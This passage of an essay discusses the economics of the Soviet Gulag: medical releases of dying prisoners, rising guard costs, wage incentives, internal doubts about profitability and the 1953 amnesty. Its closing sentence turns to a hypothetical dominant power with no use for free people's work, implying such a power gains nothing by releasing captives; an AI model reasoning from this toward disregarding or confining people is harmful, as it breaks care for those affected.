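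One man had to wait a long time before he was fit to travel home, according to an account published by the Hoover Institution. A few hundred metres from the hospital, he slipped on the icy road and froze to death.

Nakonechnyi (2020), in *‘Factory of invalids’*, estimates that the Gulag camps released about a million people on medical grounds between 1930 and 1955, and that 800,000 to 850,000 of them died as a result of their imprisonment. Including these deaths, he puts the Gulag's total at 2.5 million. Historians who accept the official records put it at 1.7 million, while one who thinks medical releases were far more common puts it at 6 million.

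These releases come closer to what the accounting rule predicts than anything else in the history of the camps. Once a prisoner produced less than his food and guards cost, the camp had no economic reason to keep him. Soviet officials could release him because a dying man outside the camp cost them nothing and didn't occupy anything they wanted.

### The cost of guards

Guarding so many people took a growing number of others away from useful work. Gregory, in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*, which opens a collection of studies that he edited with Valery Lazarev, gives these figures for the start of each year:

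| Year | Prisoners | Guards | Guards per 100 prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 1.9 million | 107,000 | 5.6 |
| 1947 | 1.7 million | 91,000 | 5.3 |
| 1951 | 2.5 million | 223,000 | 8.9 |
| 1953 | 2.5 million | 257,000 | 10.2 |

Borodkin and Ertz put spending on guards at 20–25% of what the Gulag camps spent on keeping prisoners. Security was still poor. In *Who Is the Prisoner Here?*, Gregory describes guards in torn shoes who worked 10 to 12 hours a day and often drank with the prisoners. In January 1939, about a quarter of the armed guards were prisoners. By the last years of the Gulag, some managers could keep order only by letting gangs of prisoners run the camps.

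Guarding prisoners also interfered with production. Prisoners had to move between sites to be useful, and each move gave them a chance to escape. Many managers responded by letting some prisoners move around without an escort, with or without permission from Moscow.

As machines took over more of the digging and logging, the camps needed skilled operators, who responded better to rewards than to threats. This fits Fenoaltea's distinction between work that takes effort and work that takes care. Camps shortened the sentences of prisoners who exceeded their quotas. This was very effective, but it meant losing the best workers early. In 1950 the government introduced wages for most prisoners. Officials claimed in internal reports that output per worker then rose by 14% between the first and second quarters of 1951, but they also admitted that prisoners and staff often falsified the figures. That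 year, 27% of prisoners still missed their quotas, compared with 11% of free workers in the same ministry's enterprises.

### Officials who doubted that the camps paid

In *The End of the Gulag*, Tikhonov draws on the archives of the ministry that ran the Gulag and finds that its own staff repeatedly concluded the system cost more than it produced. In 1951 Deputy Minister Mamulov proposed moving about 1.8 million prisoners out of the camps and into exile in remote regions, where they would work for wages under much lighter guard. He expected this to save the state 8 billion roubles a year. His colleagues rejected the plan, partly because it would have meant rewriting the criminal law. Stalin died in March 1953, and within three weeks the new leaders announced an amnesty. It freed 1.5 million people over the next three months, and their mix of offences was almost the same as that of the prisoners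 on Mamulov's list.

The accounts understate the waste, because prisoners seemed so cheap that planners used them on projects nobody needed. Khlevnyuk notes that the White Sea–Baltic Canal, built by more than 100,000 prisoners, operated at only 20% of capacity in 1950. The state spent 3.3 billion roubles on an Arctic railway that it never finished, and many prisoners died working on it.

The accounts may also leave out a benefit to the regime. In a model by Miller (2015), harsh camps frighten workers outside them, so the state can pay them low wages without their slacking off. If this effect was large, the Gulag could have been worthwhile for Stalin even if it lost money on every prisoner, but nobody has measured the effect well enough to know.

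The Gulag is good evidence that guarding captive people can use up much of what they produce, at least when the guards are human and badly paid. But closing most of the camps was an easy solution for the Soviet state, because the people it freed went on working for it as ordinary citizens. A dominant power with no use for free people's work would save on guards by releasing its prisoners, but gain nothing from them afterwards.
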